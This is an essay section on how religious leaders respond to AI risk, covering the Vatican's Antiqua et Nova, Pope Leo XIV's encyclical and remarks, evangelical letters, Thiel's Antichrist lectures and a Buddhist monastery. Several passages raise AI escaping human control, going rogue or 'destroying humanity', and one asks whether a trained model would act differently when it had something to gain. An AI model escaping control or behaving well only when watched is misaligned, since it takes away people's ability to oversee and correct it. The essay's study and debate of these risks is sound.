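*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note by two Vatican departments that Pope Francis approved, treats the worship of AI as idolatry, which means giving a created thing the worship owed to God. It argues that people long for meaning, that only communion with God can satisfy this longing, and that some people turn to AI instead as societies drift away from God. According to the note, AI is made from human writing and maintained by human labour, so anyone who worships it is really worshipping humanity, which "becomes enslaved to its own work".

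The Vatican thinks AI could be more seductive than the old idols because it can speak, or at least seem to. Psalm 115 mocks idols because they have mouths but do not speak. In its note on AI, the Vatican also refers to a verse in the Book of Revelation in which a statue of the beast talks.

The charge of idolatry fits Way of the Future exactly, since engineers were to build its Godhead, but not Yudkowsky, who wants nobody to build a superintelligence. The Vatican also warns against turning to AI as an "Other" greater than humanity with which to share responsibilities. That warning would apply to a minister who leaves a hard decision to a machine, even if he never prays to it. The Vatican's point that AI makes mistakes is also relevant to him.

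The argument depends on AI being inferior to its makers, which is odd for anyone worried about extinction. The Vatican calls AI "a pale reflection of humanity" and quotes the Book of Wisdom, which holds that a craftsman is better than his idol because he has life. This compares worth, not power, so an inferior AI could still be very dangerous. The Vatican also regards intelligence as a faculty of a whole person, with a body, feelings and a moral sense, and denies that today's AI can think at all. That wouldn't make AI safe either, since a virus can kill millions without thinking.

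The note discusses the danger of extinction in its section on war. The Vatican reasons that it is a small step from machines that kill precisely to machines that destroy on a large scale. It adds that some researchers see an "existential risk" to whole regions or to humanity itself, and that this danger "demands serious attention". The harm it describes starts with weapons rather than with a badly chosen goal like the one in Bostrom's paperclip example.

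The Vatican considers deliberate misuse by malicious people a more pressing concern than AI acting on its own, because nobody can predict what AI will be able to do, while history records many human atrocities. An atheist could accept this argument, since it rests on evidence. A critic could answer that past human cruelty is a poor guide to how machines would behave on their own. The Vatican gives no probability for either danger.

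### Pope Leo XIV

Pope Leo XIV, Francis's successor, chose his name partly because of AI. Leo XIII had published *Rerum Novarum*, a letter on the condition of industrial workers, in 1891. Leo XIV signed his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Vatican's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), is subtitled "On safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". In it, he places AI within Catholic social doctrine, the body of teaching on work, justice and the state that began with Leo XIII.

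Pope Leo XIV spoke more bluntly at the presentation on 25 May. He had talked with industry leaders, and some "very troubling voices" had warned him of autonomous weapons beyond effective human control. These conversations convinced him that AI "needs to be disarmed", according to The Catholic Weekly's *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed* (2026).

Much of Pope Leo XIV's teaching on AI concerns harms that don't require a superintelligence. In November 2025 he told a conference on childhood and AI that algorithms can easily manipulate the young. A chatbot that keeps a lonely teenager talking all night could justify that worry without endangering humanity. In *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting* (2026), he told Catholic legislators that human dignity and AI was "one of the defining questions of our age". *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form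 of domination'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he also warned them that algorithms were creating a new form of domination and that AI threatened the family.

TGCOM24's *Papa Leone XIV* also quotes Pope Leo asking whether people will be able to control these machines in future or will become victims of their own inventions. In September 2026, after President Trump had called the idea of AI going rogue a hoax, a reporter on Leo's flight home from France asked him what the United States and China should do to prevent catastrophe. Boston 25 News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* reports that Leo replied that the experts' concerns were not "fake news". He said a Vatican commission was looking for ways to keep AI from "destroying humanity or removing humanity from the conversation".

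The encyclical had already called for strict regulation and a slowdown. Wysocki (2026), in *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’*, points out that Pope Leo was discussing a pause long before AI executives took up the subject that month.

Pope Leo professes a creed in which Christ returns to judge the living and the dead, but he doesn't talk about AI in apocalyptic terms. He told reporters that he was not in panic mode, slept at night and was "relatively optimistic" about finding solutions. He based his concern on the warnings of specialists, which is sensible but makes his own warning second-hand.

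### The evangelical letter and the Statement on Superintelligence

On 21 May 2025 the American evangelical ministers Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez sent President Trump an open letter about AI, which other Christians later signed. Both men had access to him. Rodriguez had spoken at his first inauguration, and Moore had served on his evangelical board during the 2016 campaign, according to TIME's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*.

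The ministers' text, which appears in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), is favorable to both the president and the technology. The ministers credit "Divine Providence" with making Trump the world's leader and ask him to appoint an advisory council that includes people of faith. They want AI tools that cure diseases, but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They don't want AI to slow down, and they write that "we must win" the race to develop it.

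Those demands are compatible only if America can win the race without building smarter-than-human machines. The companies in the race may be aiming to build exactly those machines. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the October 2025 open letter that called for a ban, notes that many leading AI companies openly aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade.

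Moore also signed that statement, as did Walter Kim, who heads the National Association of Evangelicals, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the papacy on AI. Hardin (2026) quotes both evangelicals in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Kim objected to a rush to build "machines and mechanisms we cannot control", which he said could undermine AI's potential to relieve suffering. Moore went further and called the creation of superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral" and completely unnecessary. Engineers can investigate whether it is dangerous, and doctors can say whether narrower tools would cure the same diseases, but no test would show whether it is immoral.

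Signatures don't show which concern led people to sign. The statement's preamble mentions economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom, dignity and control before possible extinction. The letter to Trump likewise expresses a fear of losing control and claims that virtually all religious traditions warn against a world without work. A perfectly obedient superintelligence would remove the worry about control but make the worry about work worse, because employers would have every reason to use it.

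The day after the statement's release, Christian and Jewish leaders meeting in Rome signed another one. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* reports that the signatories included Moore, Kim, Rabbi David Bashevkin and the Israeli philosopher Micah Goodman. EPPC (2025), a conservative think tank in Washington whose president also signed, quotes the document's appeal to people of faith, "who number more than 6 billion worldwide", though probably very few of them have heard of the document.

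Campaigners on existential risk have encouraged this alliance. TIME reports that the Future of Life Institute shared the letter to Trump with journalists. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025) describes a programme, which the Future of Life Institute also supports, to equip pastors, imams and religious teachers to talk about the risks of AI. None of this was secret, and clergy are as entitled as anyone to take advice. But a minister who warns about uncontrollable machines after talking to the campaigners is passing on their assessment rather than independently confirming it.

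### Preaching on the Book of Revelation

Some clergy speak of AI as a sign of the end times. *AI Has a God Problem* (Higgins, 2026), published in The Wall Street Journal, describes a sermon by Joseph Hutchinson, a 74-year-old Baptist pastor in Orangeburg, South Carolina. Hutchinson began with the Book of Revelation, explained how AI fits into the end times and warned that "AI wants to be God". He preached on the subject because his congregation of about 150 kept asking about it. He said that in about 50 years of preaching he had not seen as much anxiety about anything else, including wars and the economy.

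Hutchinson told Higgins that when people hear others projecting doom, they conclude that "the preacher must have been right, and the Bible must be right". This reasoning is circular. A worshipper takes a researcher's gloomy forecast as a sign that the prophecy is true, then finds the forecast more believable because the Bible seems to predict it. The researcher may be right, but this apparent agreement with the Bible adds no new evidence for the forecast.

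Such a sermon doesn't necessarily recruit anyone for the campaign against superintelligence, either. In Billet's survey, people who expected the end of the world to have a divine cause were less willing to support extreme action against global risks. Higgins still sees a political danger for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, because churches are good at helping worried people make demands. One small congregation is not enough evidence to estimate how many pastors preach this way.

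### Thiel's Antichrist lectures

Peter Thiel, an investor and early funder of Yudkowsky's institute, draws the opposite lesson from the same part of the Bible. In September and October 2025 he gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco, and The Guardian and The Washington Post obtained recordings.

Thiel accepts that nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI might bring about Armageddon. But he fears that people will be so frightened of this that they accept a single world authority with the power to stop dangerous science everywhere. He thinks nobody could escape such a government, and that the Antichrist could gain power by talking constantly about catastrophe and promising to prevent it. Thiel cites Paul's warning that sudden destruction will come when people are saying "peace and safety". He said the Antichrist of this century would be "a luddite who wants to stop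 all science", someone like Yudkowsky or the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg.

The argument is still serious without the Antichrist. Anyone weighing a ban on AI has to count the risk of permanent tyranny among its drawbacks, since that too would be an existential catastrophe. If a ban would cut the chance of extinction by five percentage points and raise the chance of permanent tyranny by one, it would be worth having unless permanent tyranny is more than five times as bad as extinction. Thiel would presumably dispute both figures, but his disagreement with Yudkowsky would then at least be empirical.

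Thiel has a weaker case for thinking that regulation leads to a world government. Most countries have joined the chemical weapons treaty, which includes inspections of chemical plants, and they still have their own governments. A treaty on AI might need to be more intrusive, but inspecting large data centres would be far less restrictive than stopping all science, which Yudkowsky has never proposed. AI could also help a tyrant watch everyone. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked Thiel whether his own investments in military and surveillance technology might serve the Antichrist, Thiel replied that he didn't think he was doing that.

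Invoking the Antichrist also makes the argument harder to correct. If the Antichrist would use persuasive warnings about catastrophe, then the more persuasive a warning is, the more suspicious it looks. Someone who reasoned this way could never learn from a warning that a danger was real.

### A Buddhist monastery

Soryu Forall, who trained as a Zen monk, thinks that superhuman AI could end human life. He founded a monastery in Vermont, the Monastic Academy for the Preservation of Life on Earth. According to Annie Lowrey's 2023 profile in The Atlantic, he wants to bring more people to the Buddhist path, influence the people who build AI, and find out whether monks can put the Buddha's enlightenment into the machine itself.

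Buddhism has no creator God whose place a machine could take, so Forall has no need to warn of idolatry. He can consider a wise AI worth attempting, while the Vatican sees a risk that we will worship our own work. In that respect he is closer to the researchers who try to give AI safe goals, and he shares their problem of making sure that training changes how a model acts. Monks may know a good deal about how a person becomes less greedy, but their training was designed for people with bodies. A model trained on every Buddhist scripture would certainly learn to talk like a monk, but engineers would still need to find out how it acted when it had something to gain.

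### What religious opposition adds

Churches can bring many people into a debate that a few companies would otherwise dominate. In June 2025 Logos & Sofia (2025), a coalition of American faith leaders, wrote to the leaders of Congress to oppose a proposed moratorium on state regulation of AI. The Senate removed the moratorium a week later by 99 votes to 1. State attorneys general, governors and child safety groups had also opposed it, so nobody can say how much the religious leaders contributed. The Future of Life Institute counted almost 65,000 signatures on its own statement in the first month. Its later list of open letters gives 134,015, with no count of those from believers.

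Religious leaders also have words for things that risk analysts find awkward to express. "Dignity", for example, can describe what a worker loses when a machine takes his job, even if the state pays him the same wage. Many people who would never read an estimate of extinction risk immediately understand that loss.

People who object to superintelligence as playing God would object whether the machine was safe or lethal, so their objection can't help anyone judge whether it would cause extinction. They may be right that nobody should build it, but somebody still has to assess the danger.

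Religious teaching has more to contribute on the question of severity, because judging whether humanity has lost its potential requires some idea of what human life is for. If a kind machine governed the world and contented people sang hymns to it, the Vatican would see people enslaved to their own creation, while Theta Noir's mythology presents something like this as a happy ending. A risk analyst who ignores the purpose of human life implicitly assumes that comfort is enough.

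The alliance between churches and AI safety campaigners may not last if engineers make a convincing case that they could control a superintelligence. Kim's stated objection would then lose most of its force, and the ban could end under the October 2025 statement once the public agreed too. But anyone who shares Moore's view that building such a machine is immoral would still want it stopped.
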